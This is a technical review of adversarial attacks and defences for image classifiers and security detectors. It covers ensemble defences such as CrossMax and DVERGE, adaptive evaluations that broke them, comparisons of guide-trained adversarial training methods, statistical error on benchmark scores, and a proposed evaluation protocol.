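The attacks' progress over time also fits this explanation. On GAL and DVERGE, the attack without reweighting did better for roughly the first ten steps but then struggled to improve, while the reweighted attack kept finding adversarial examples. On three of the ensembles tested, MORA needed at most 31 steps to outperform 500 steps of AutoAttack's two gradient-based attacks.

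Yu and colleagues tested each defence in ensembles of three, five and eight members, with all three ways of combining predictions, for a total of 36 ensembles. At a budget of 0.02, 27 of them had at most 2% accuracy. At 0.03, close to the usual budget, none reached 5%.

DVERGE with eight members is the exception at small budgets. Its accuracy at 0.01 was only about a point below the 56.5% that Yang and colleagues had reported. Yu and colleagues suggest that DVERGE does better because its members train on one another's adversarial examples, much as in adversarial training, while the other three methods rely on penalties in the loss. At 0.03, however, MORA reduced DVERGE's accuracy to 2.3%, compared with the 10.7% Yang and colleagues measured with PGD.

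The TRS figures are weaker evidence against the original method. The retrained ensembles classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, and their baseline robust accuracy at 0.01 was already 20–24%, less than half of what the TRS paper reported. Some of the shortfall may come from the retraining.

### Sums, averages and votes under attack

The rule for combining predictions can make an ensemble look much more robust than it is. With three members and a budget of 0.01, ADP's accuracy under baseline attacks was 41.6% with a majority vote, 29.1% with averaged probabilities and 3.4% with summed logits. MORA reduced all three to below 0.4%, so the differences came almost entirely from how well each rule hid the gradients.

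The choice of rule does make a difference in stronger ensembles. Under MORA at 0.01, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 46.1% with a vote, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with summed logits. Summing lets one badly fooled member override two correct ones, but it also takes confidence into account, which a vote ignores. With margins of +5, −0.1 and −0.1, the vote is wrong by two to one, while the logits favour the right class by 4.8. To beat a vote, an attacker only has to push enough members just past the boundary, whereas beating a sum also requires overcoming the confidence of the members that are still correct.

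In practice, a few fooled members can override the majority. MORA fooled some ensembles of eight models by fooling only three members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and only two when it summed logits. Ensembles that summed logits were still harder to attack overall, presumably because it takes a large perturbation to push two members' logits far enough to outweigh the other six.

Summing isn't always the best rule. Devvrit and colleagues found that voting helped a mixed group of adversarially trained networks but did worse than summing for three networks trained with TRADES. A designer has to test each ensemble with an attack suited to how it combines predictions.

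### An ensemble made from one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a rule for combining predictions that is meant to stop a minority of fooled members from dominating the result. The members can be layers of a single network, each making its own prediction.

The defence makes four copies of the image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the small copies to full size and stacks all four into one input for the network. The human eye inspired this design, because it moves constantly and so never works from a single still frame.

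Fort and Lakshminarayanan then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer of the network. An attack that changed the last layer's prediction from dog to car left most of the earlier layers still predicting dog. When they attacked a chosen layer directly, the perturbation mainly fooled nearby layers. Early, middle and late layers behaved almost like three separate groups.

Limited transfer between members is promising, but as with DVERGE, it doesn't rule out a joint attack. The defence also needs a combining rule that forces the attacker to fool many layers at once, which is the purpose of CrossMax.

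### How CrossMax works

CrossMax takes the logits of all the predictors and applies three steps:

- Subtract each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0 and the others score less.
- For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
- Take the median score for each class and choose the class with the highest median.

When the predictors are layers of one network, the last step uses the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

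Here is an example with three predictors, the third of which an attack has badly fooled:

| Stage | Predictor | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| After the first step | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| | 3 | −12 | −11 | 0 |
| After the second step | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| | 3 | −12 | −9 | 0 |
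| Median | | 0 | −2 | −5 |

Summing the original logits gives 11 for "dog" and 12 for "truck", so the fooled predictor determines the result. CrossMax easily picks "dog". Raising predictor 3's truck logit from 12 to 100 would not change the median for "truck".

The second step is harder to justify. It raises "cat" from a median of −4 to −2, although no predictor favours "cat". After this step, every class has a top score of 0, so the winner is the class whose median score is closest to its highest score. If all the predictors gave identical logits, all the classes would tie at 0. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this step less intuitive and explain it as a way to reward consistent support over a single outlier.

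But it made a large difference in their tests. They attacked ten ordinary ResNet-18s using two of AutoAttack's four attacks and a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second, 22% with both in the order above, and 0% with both in the reverse order.

Combining three of these layered networks with CrossMax, without any adversarial training, gave 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under attack. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, with a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 90.2% and 67.7%.

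Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on this network produced shapes that people could recognise as the target class, whereas attacks on most networks produce what looks like noise. They suggest that a model whose adversarial examples are recognisable in this way will also be robust. After trying variants of CrossMax, they judged that the network was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

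### Attacking a copy that averages

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), whose evaluators included Carlini and Tramèr, reached the opposite conclusion. It found severe gradient masking from both the defence's randomness and its combining rule.

The median causes much of the trouble. In the example above, the median for "truck" comes from predictor 1. If a small change to the image lifts predictor 2's score for "truck" above predictor 1's, the median switches to predictor 2, and the gradient suddenly comes from a different part of the network. The same thing can happen at each maximum that CrossMax subtracts. The resulting loss surface is spiky, so a gradient measured at one point is of little use for predicting the loss a short distance away. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as a benefit, a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". The switching hinders an attacker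 who follows the gradients, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

The random noise also makes the gradients harder to follow, but AutoAttack's randomised version already averages over some random draws, so CrossMax was probably the larger obstacle in the original tests.

The central stage of the new attack therefore avoids CrossMax. The attacker makes a copy of the defence that averages the predictors' outputs, computes a perturbation on the copy and applies it to the real defence. The copy has the same weights and layers, so the same changes to an image fool the same predictors. It differs only in the combining rule, and an average has a much smoother gradient than a median. This is a transfer attack with a source model almost identical to the target, and it is similar in approach to BPDA.

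The evaluators combined this transfer with standard adaptive techniques at the usual budget of 8/255. In the corrected results, accuracy fell as follows:

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The experiments used 100 test images and ten runs. With that sample size, the error on the lower figures is roughly three points, which is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points.

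The defence still provides some robustness, since an ordinary network would have almost no accuracy left at this budget. But it falls well short of adversarial training with TRADES, which keeps about 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The recognisable shapes in the defence's adversarial examples were poor evidence of robustness.

### The bug in the first version

The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, partly because of a programming error. Fort (2025) describes the error in detail in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

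The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, PGD correctly clipped the image to within 8/255 of its starting point, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output when it should have started from the original image. A pixel that began at 50 could therefore reach 58 after one round, 66 after two and 210 after twenty. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. One of the published attack's images had an easily visible change of 83/255.

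Fort noticed the problem when a separate implementation that tracked perturbation size failed to reproduce the results. Jie Zhang, the evaluation's first author, confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected version credits Fort with finding the error.

The episode is a reason to publish attack code and perturbed images, because an evaluation can make a defence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger if the attack is weak.

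Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness, arguing in part that the evaluators attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook. Fort tested a stronger version, built from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, with an adaptive attack that stayed within the budget. In a preliminary measurement, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the evaluators' 13.6%, but both the models and the attacks were different. A comparable network had kept 46% under AutoAttack, so even Fort's own adaptive attack seems to have removed a large part of the measured robustness.

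The other argument is that the network may be right about some of the images counted as successful attacks. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network that a perturbed image of a house showed a road, and that a perturbed image of the sea showed a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer a fair test of the network.

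This is a reasonable point about tiny images, where a change of 8/255 can matter more than in a large photograph. But two examples and a restricted set of answers provide very little evidence of how common such images are. A proper test would ask people to label a random sample of successful attacks, without a short list of options, and compare those labels with the ones they give the same images before the attack. The defence would benefit only if the attack had changed the class people see in a large share of the images.

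### A second output as a lock

Some defences combine several outputs of one network to detect attacks instead of outvoting them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, gave a classifier a second output and trained it to predict a partner label for each class. The partner was the class that a simple attack was least likely to turn the original into. For example, if the attack almost never turned dogs into trucks, "truck" would be the partner label for "dog".

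On a clean photograph of a dog, the first output should be "dog" and the second "truck". The system rejects any input whose two outputs aren't a known pair. An attacker who doesn't know about the second output may change the first to "cat" but is unlikely to also change the second to the label paired with "cat".

Wang and colleagues recognised that an informed attacker could learn the pairs by querying the network and then attack both outputs at once, using a weighted sum of two losses. To prevent this, they added a "gradient lock", a few extra layers that connect the two outputs and lengthen the gradient's path. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 images of handwritten digits per setting, counting any wrong label as a success. Against the original network, the attack succeeded on every image. With the lock, it succeeded on 8% of images at its lowest confidence setting and on none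 at higher settings.

The protection comes from vanishing gradients, and Wang and colleagues admit in a footnote that gradient masking "is not the best way of defence". They also say attacks that choose pixels by how strongly each affects the output can still find adversarial examples when the attacker knows the defence. They exclude attackers who know everything because, they say, such attacks are nearly impossible to stop, so their results can't support a claim of white-box robustness. An attacker with the weights could replace the lock with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does.

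### Ensembles outside image classification

The same problem appears in computer security, where ensembles are common. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested 12 detectors of network intrusions, malicious software and spam. Their ensembles included groups of neural networks, groups of decision trees, and mixtures of both.

Decision trees have no gradients for an attacker to follow, but the boundary attack and HopSkipJump need only the detector's decisions. They evaded the tree ensemble 99.7% of the time on a network intrusion dataset and the mixed ensemble 96.6% of the time.

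Zhang and colleagues also tested weighted combinations of attacks. Equal weights sometimes did worse than the best single attack, much as averaging gradients can do worse than using one well-chosen member's gradient. They then used an optimiser to tune the weights against the specific detector. After 19 attempts on the intrusion data, it settled on a 7:3 mixture of two attacks, and this mixture succeeded 99.5% of the time. In the main comparison, the tuned attacks succeeded against the ensembles more than 50% of the time on both datasets.

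These attacks adapt only by tuning the mixture, so attacks redesigned around how each ensemble works might succeed even more often. The perturbation budgets apply to features such as the timing and size of network traffic, so the success rates cannot be compared with those on CIFAR-10.

In reply, Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on several attacks, weighted so that the detector resists all of them. On the spam data, the trained detector stopped 100% of single-step attacks and 88.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. A detector trained on whichever attack was strongest for each input stopped 75.9% and 98.2%, respectively. The new method did worse against Carlini–Wagner attacks but had the better worst case, which is what matters if the attacker can choose the attack.

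### Making the members robust themselves

Image defenders can make the same move and train each member adversarially. Yu and colleagues tested this with adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at a budget of 0.03, again with averaged probabilities:

| Members | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78% | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| 5 | 86.09% | 42.40% | 40.85% | 40.75% |
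| 8 | 86.69% | 40.58% | 39.40% | 39.35% |

With adversarial training, the ensemble keeps most of its robustness under MORA, an attack designed for ensembles. MORA is also barely stronger than AutoAttack here, which suggests that the members' gradients have become much easier to follow. But when the three-member version used a majority vote, it kept 55.4% accuracy under PGD and only 38.2% under MORA, so adversarial training doesn't remove the gradient masking that voting causes.

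Yu and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger ensembles were less robust. Clean accuracy rose by about three points as robust accuracy fell by about three, so this may be the familiar trade-off between the two. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that adding diverse members makes an ensemble safer. In Yang and colleagues' own results, adding DVERGE to adversarial training similarly raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.03.

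Fort and Lakshminarayanan also added light adversarial training to their defence, and reported 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. These figures are weak evidence of how much the training helped, because the same test overstated the robustness of the version without adversarial training by 51 and 34 points respectively, and CrossMax still obstructs the attack. Running the attack through a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax would give a better estimate.

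Researchers have also revised error-correcting ensembles, whose members answer yes-or-no questions, since Tramèr and colleagues broke an early version. Each class has its own pattern of answers. If the patterns for "dog" and "truck" differ in all five answers, an attacker has to flip three to make "truck" the closer match. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, accept that most ensembles remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They changed the architecture, encouraged the members to differ and tested the result against adaptive attacks. The new ensemble was more robust than an ordinary one, and an adversarial training method made for these codes improved it further.

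*Learning from Peers* (2025) trains ensemble members adversarially and collaboratively. It tests them with AutoAttack and three 20-step attacks at a budget of 0.031, none of which adapts to how the ensemble combines predictions. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the DVERGE results suggest AutoAttack may be close to adequate. If it takes a vote or uses any rule that switches between members, as CrossMax does, an evaluator would need to add MORA or an attack through a smooth copy before trusting the score.

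## Do standard benchmark scores support the robustness claims?

A guide-trained target is a single network, so AutoAttack can run on it without the problems that votes and medians cause. The LBGAT, DYNAT, D2R and AdaGAT papers all report AutoAttack scores for WideResNet-34-10 on the same datasets. The four methods are still hard to rank because the papers use different versions of LBGAT as the baseline, DYNAT's best result relies on extra techniques, and some numbers in the text don't match the tables.

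### The published scores

The PGD columns give accuracy after 50 steps, except in the two rows from LBGAT's own paper, which used 20.

| Method | Paper giving the scores | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | D2R | 85.17% | 54.88% | 51.69% | 60.89% | 31.45% | 27.86% |
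| TRADES | D2R | 85.72% | 55.90% | 53.40% | 58.61% | 28.56% | 25.94% |
| LBGAT, TRADES weight 0 | LBGAT | 88.22% | 57.55% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 33.01% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT, TRADES weight 6 | LBGAT | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |
| LBGAT | D2R | 88.22% | 54.30% | 52.23% | 60.64% | 34.62% | 29.33% |
| LBGAT | AdaGAT | not reported | 54.30% | 52.23% | not reported | 30.42% | 27.16% |
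| AdaGAT, square-root version | AdaGAT | not reported | 56.78% | 53.87% | not reported | 31.35% | 27.79% |
| D2R with CAG | D2R | 85.68% | 56.73% | 54.65% | 61.72% | 35.01% | 29.61% |
| DYNAT with AWP, a TRADES term and its own perturbation rule | DYNAT | 86.21% | 58.02% | 55.30% | 58.87% | 35.05% | 29.70% |

DYNAT has the highest AutoAttack score on both datasets, but only when combined with AWP and TRADES. Liu and colleagues left AWP out of D2R to keep the comparison fair. In their table, AWP alone scores 2.2 points above ordinary adversarial training. That gap is about as large as D2R's lead over LBGAT, so the difference between the D2R and DYNAT scores is weak evidence about which way of using a guide is better.

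D2R compares well with both versions of LBGAT on CIFAR-10. Increasing LBGAT's TRADES weight from 0 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and improves accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.3 points. D2R beats the weight-6 version by 3.7 points on clean images and 1.5 points under AutoAttack.

### What a PGD score can hide

The clearest warning about PGD scores in these papers comes from a single-network method, GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training). It gives more weight during training to images that PGD can fool in a few steps. These are its CIFAR-10 scores beside those of other methods:

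| Method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 60.64% | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| MART | 58.98% | 58.06% | 54.58% | 51.10% |
| D2R with CAG | 58.50% | 56.73% | 56.66% | 54.65% |
| TRADES | 56.75% | 55.90% | 53.87% | 53.40% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.07% | 54.88% | 53.91% | 51.69% |
| LBGAT | 56.25% | 54.30% | 54.29% | 52.23% |

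GAIRAT is the most robust method in the table under PGD and the least robust under AutoAttack, where its accuracy is 18.4 points lower. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, so running it for longer would not have exposed the problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy by another 13.2 points. GAIRAT seems to have made the model resistant specifically to attacks that maximise cross-entropy, the same kind of attack that produced its training images.

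Some gap between PGD and AutoAttack is normal. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested ten of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models. For the nine single-network models, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD on the cross-entropy. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 2.1 points for LBGAT and D2R, 2.7 for the best version of DYNAT and 2.9 for AdaGAT, so none of the four shows the unusually large gap seen with GAIRAT.

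On CIFAR-100, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is 5.4 points for D2R and 3.6 for ordinary adversarial training. D2R's gap isn't alarming, because Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks had gaps of 3.2 to 5.5 points. But PGD does exaggerate D2R's lead over ordinary adversarial training, which is 3.6 points under PGD and only 1.8 under AutoAttack.

Using a guide model doesn't prevent this kind of overestimate. When Liu and colleagues combined DYNAT with GAIRAT, the WideResNet target had 60.20% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 42.60% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 target had 62.30% and 37.90%. The guide raised GAIRAT's AutoAttack score by about two points in each case, but the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack scores remained large.

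### Where the papers disagree

D2R and AdaGAT seem to use different versions of LBGAT as their CIFAR-100 baseline. AdaGAT reports 27.16% for LBGAT under AutoAttack, which is close to what Cui and colleagues report with a TRADES weight of 0. D2R reports 29.33%, almost identical to their score with a weight of 6. D2R's clean accuracy for LBGAT, 60.64%, also appears in one of their rows for the weight-6 version.

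On CIFAR-10, however, D2R's baseline has a clean accuracy of 88.22%, which is the figure for the version with weight 0. D2R therefore appears to use the more accurate version of LBGAT on CIFAR-10 and the more robust version on CIFAR-100. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 depends on which version it is compared with. D2R is 1.1 points more accurate on clean images and 0.3 points more robust than the version with weight 6. It is 2.6 points more robust than the version with weight 0, but 8.3 points less accurate on clean images.

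Whether AdaGAT improves on LBGAT also depends on which version of LBGAT is the baseline. AdaGAT's 27.79% on CIFAR-100 is 0.6 points above the LBGAT baseline in its own table, but 1.5 points below the more robust version that Cui and colleagues had already published. Without a clean accuracy from Liu and colleagues, a reader can't tell which version is the fairer comparison.

Some figures in the text of the papers are wrong. In D2R, Liu and colleagues claim a 2.47-point gain over LBGAT under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-100, but their table gives D2R 35.01% and LBGAT 34.62%, a gain of 0.39 points. D2R's lead of 2.47 points is over another method, LAS-AT, which uses a second trainable network to help generate its training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the text understates the gains for the version with CAG. It gives about 2.3 points under PGD and 1.81 under AutoAttack, which are the gains for the version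 without CAG. The table supports 2.43 and 2.42.

AdaGAT makes a similar error. Its text reports 7.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, against LBGAT's 6.75%, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. But its table lists both figures under the Carlini–Wagner attack and has no AutoAttack column for that dataset. These scores also can't be compared with D2R's Tiny ImageNet scores, which are about three times as high under the same attack, because AdaGAT's images were cropped to 32 pixels a side, while D2R's were apparently full size.

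### Two scores for the same baseline

LBGAT's CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack is 52.86% in its own paper and 52.23% in the D2R and AdaGAT papers. A small difference in the perturbation budget could explain most of this gap. Cui and colleagues used 0.031, which is a tenth of a brightness level below 8/255 (about 0.0314). LBGAT loses about 35 points of accuracy over roughly eight levels, so a tenth of a level should lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. If the later test used 8/255, about 0.2 points of the gap would remain unexplained.

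The PGD scores differ much more. Cui and colleagues report 57.55% for LBGAT under 20-step PGD, while AdaGAT's table lists 54.66%. Both attacks use 20 steps, so the step size, starting point or trained weights must differ. The name "PGD-20" doesn't specify the step size or starting point, so two papers that use it may not have run the same test.

### Is a two-point lead more than noise?

A score on 10,000 test images would change a little if someone drew a different 10,000 images from the same source. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

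√( p(1 − p) / n )

For D2R's 54.65%, this comes to 0.50 points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 53.7% to 55.6%.

Small samples can be misleading. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a tutorial that runs two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 images and leaves a network with 52% accuracy. The full AutoAttack on the full test set leaves the same network with 59.53%. The weaker attack gave the lower score because the standard error on 50 images is about seven points.

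When two networks face the same images, the error on the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. Let b be the number of images that only the first network gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c) / n

D2R's lead over LBGAT's own published score is 1.79 points, so b − c is 179. If exactly one of the two networks is correct on 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.32 points, and the lead is more than five times as large. Even with 3,000 such images, the standard error would be only 0.55 points. D2R's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore very unlikely to come from a lucky set of test images.

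The other leads are less secure. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, D2R beats LBGAT by 28 images out of 10,000, and DYNAT's best version beats LBGAT by 37. If the models in each comparison disagree on 1,000 images, either lead is about one standard error. On CIFAR-10, the closest rival in D2R's own table is RAT, which adds random noise to a network's weights during training. RAT scored 54.20%, 45 images behind D2R.

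None of this allows for chance in training. Two runs of the same method start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, so their scores differ, but none of these results includes the spread over several runs. In the DYNAT paper, Liu and colleagues write that repeated runs gave identical results and that this rules out randomness. Identical results mean that every run used the same random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. Runs with different seeds would show how much the score depends on those choices.

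D2R's own tests provide slight evidence that scores can vary. Two of its settings differ by only 0.1 points under 50-step PGD but by 1.1 under AutoAttack. One has a small KL term and no clean-output term, and the other has the reverse. The difference may be real or may reflect variation between runs. A copying error is also possible, because the lower score, 51.69%, is exactly the score the paper gives for ordinary adversarial training.

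All eight of the new AutoAttack scores in DYNAT's CIFAR-10 tables end in a zero (49.20%, 52.10%, 54.10%, 55.30% and so on), but its PGD scores don't. This would happen if the AutoAttack test used only 1,000 images, because each image would count for 0.1 points. If so, the standard error on the headline score of 55.30% is 1.6 points, rather than the 0.5 points it would be on the full test set of 10,000. The scores might instead have been rounded, although it would be strange to round only one column.

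D2R outperforms LBGAT on three datasets, which is the best evidence that it is an improvement. On full-size Tiny ImageNet, with the same architecture and training schedule, D2R reached 19.51% under AutoAttack and LBGAT reached 18.32%, with almost the same clean accuracy. The advantage is modest but consistent, and running each method with three or more seeds would show how reliable it is.

### The guide-target methods on a public leaderboard

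RobustBench gives a broader comparison than the tables in these papers. The list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software package has entries up to 2024. The best CIFAR-10 network in it has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. D2R's robust accuracy is 54.65%, about 19 points lower.

Most of that gap comes from network size and training data, not from guides. The leading network is a far larger WideResNet-94-16, trained with a great deal of artificially generated data. Extra data makes a large difference even to small networks. A PreActResNet-18, about the size of the guide in LBGAT, reaches 58.50% after training on 100 million generated images, which is higher than any of the guide-trained WideResNets.

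A fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed. The list has 16 networks that use WideResNet-34-10, and nine of them score higher than D2R:

| WideResNet-34-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | 85.31% | 57.09% |
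| LAS-AT | 84.98% | 56.26% |
| AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| D2R with CAG (not in the list) | 85.68% | 54.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% |

The second network in the table is more accurate than LBGAT on clean images and about five points more robust. It achieves this without a guide, by altering the training images in a better way. Combining guide-target training with such methods might improve results further, but none of the four papers tests this.

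AWP and LAS-AT score 53.90% and 53.58% in D2R's table, more than two points below their RobustBench entries, which are for stronger versions of each method. D2R's claim to beat other adversarial training methods therefore holds for the versions in its table but not for the best published versions. The RobustBench entry for AWP, which combines it with TRADES and uses no guide, also weakens the case for DYNAT. DYNAT's best result uses a guide with both AWP and TRADES, yet it is 0.9 points less robust than that entry, though its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher.

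GAIRAT also has an entry, with a high score of 59.64% measured with AutoAttack rather than PGD. That network used a slightly different architecture and extra training data. The 18-point gap applies to a particular trained network, so a tester can't infer it from the method alone.

### When is a standard test enough?

RobustBench is more optimistic about standard tests than Tramèr and colleagues are. It argues that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, and that a fixed test can measure robustness mostly accurately if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts. Its rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying an image, and models that run an optimisation loop at test time, because these features often cause gradient masking.

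A guide-trained target satisfies all three rules. The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" breaks at least the rule against randomness, and AutoAttack overstated its accuracy by 51 points. This difference is a good reason to trust AutoAttack more on D2R than on an elaborate ensemble.

The maintainers flag entries for which AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, partly to stop designers from tuning defences to AutoAttack. For each model, they want to list the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has found.

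### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can still miss adversarial examples when the target is a single deterministic network. One known cause is imbalanced gradients, which Ma and colleagues identified. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the logit of the true class. If one part is much larger, it determines the direction of the search, even when following the smaller part would lead to an adversarial example.

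Here is an invented example. The attacker changes a photograph of a dog along one direction, t is the share of the budget used, and the logits change in straight lines between the columns:

| | t = −1 | t = −0.25 | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Truck logit | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Loss (truck minus dog) | +1 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

At the original image, moving right lowers the dog logit at a rate of 4, and moving left raises the truck logit at a rate of 2. The dog logit has the steeper slope, so PGD moves right. It stops at t = 0.25, where the loss is still negative and any further movement would reduce it. The adversarial example is at the other end, t = −1.

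The margin decomposition attack, also by Ma and colleagues, deals with this by splitting the search into two stages. The first stage follows only one part of the loss, and the second follows the whole loss from where the first ended. Successive restarts alternate which part the first stage follows. In the example, a first stage that only raises the truck logit moves left to t = −1, and the attack succeeds.

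A random start to the left of −0.25 would also have worked, because the dog logit is flat there. But with thousands of pixels, a random start is much less likely to land where the dominant part has no influence.

Xie and colleagues kept the two stages but computed the margin on probabilities instead of logits, as GAMA does. They call the result the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). Let p be the probability of the true class and q that of the strongest wrong class. The difference between the two logits equals log q − log p, so the logit margin gives equal weight to raising log q and lowering log p. The gradient of the probability margin is

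∇(q − p) = q · ∇log q − p · ∇log p

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the attack puts six times as much weight on lowering log p as on raising log q. As the wrong class's probability q rises toward p, the two weights become equal. PMA spends 25 of its 100 steps on the first stage. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero.

### Seventeen attacks instead of four

Xie and colleagues then measured how much accuracy AutoAttack had missed. They took the ten CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if it survived PMA and 16 other attacks. These are the results for three of the models:

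| Attack | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Mixture of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step PGD on the cross-entropy | 70.31% | 73.60% | 74.96% |
| Margin decomposition | 67.42% | 70.74% | 68.59% |
| PMA | 67.33% | 70.67% | 68.43% |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 70.70% | 68.06% |
| All 17 attacks together | 67.20% | 70.56% | 67.07% |

Together, the 17 attacks reduced accuracy to between 0.07 and 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure on the nine single networks, and to 0.99 points below it on the model that mixes the outputs of two networks. PMA alone came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all ten models and took about 3% of the time. PMA plus one targeted attack gave slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested, in a quarter of the time.

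This is a fairly demanding check because the models come from the top of a leaderboard, and networks whose robustness AutoAttack badly overestimates would tend to rank there. But most of the 17 attacks are versions of PGD with different losses, and none targets a specific defence, so they could all miss the same weakness.

The public leaderboard for the TRADES network provides some evidence from attackers who could choose their own methods. After years of attempts, the best attack there lowers accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points more than AutoAttack does.

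A guide-trained target has the same architecture as many of these networks and also trains on PGD-like perturbations, so AutoAttack's error on it is probably well under a point. An error of that size couldn't explain D2R's lead over LBGAT on CIFAR-10, but it could easily account for the 0.28-point lead on CIFAR-100. This estimate is less certain because LBGAT and its successors train the target to match another network's logits, which could change the balance between the two parts of the margin. None of the ten models that Xie and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 was an LBGAT, DYNAT, D2R or AdaGAT target. Running PMA on these four published methods would test the estimate and take little compute.

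Even an accurate AutoAttack score applies only to images like those in the test set. Xie and colleagues also tested five leading ImageNet networks on a million captioned photographs from the web. Because these photographs had no ImageNet labels, the researchers measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the network's original prediction. Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on the web photographs. Some of the drop must come from photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which have no right answer and whose predictions may be easy to change. The drop is still large, and the ranking of the five networks also changed.

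### A test protocol for a guide-model defence

The following protocol would settle most open questions about a method like D2R. It assumes the attacker has the weights of both the target and guide models.

1. **Train several copies.** Train the guide and target together at least three times with different random seeds, and do the same for LBGAT. Choose settings such as D2R's α and β on images held out from the training set, because choosing them on the test images inflates the final score. Report clean accuracy and the spread of every score. The attacks below then run on each trained target.

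2. **Run PGD with several losses.** Use the cross-entropy, the logit margin and the probability margin, with the two-stage search for the margins, and also target each wrong class in turn. Start with 100 steps and keep doubling the number until accuracy stops falling. Restarts should add to the length of the attack. When Xie and colleagues divided a fixed 100 steps among five restarts, one network's measured accuracy rose from 67.72% to 68.18%, so the attack had become weaker.

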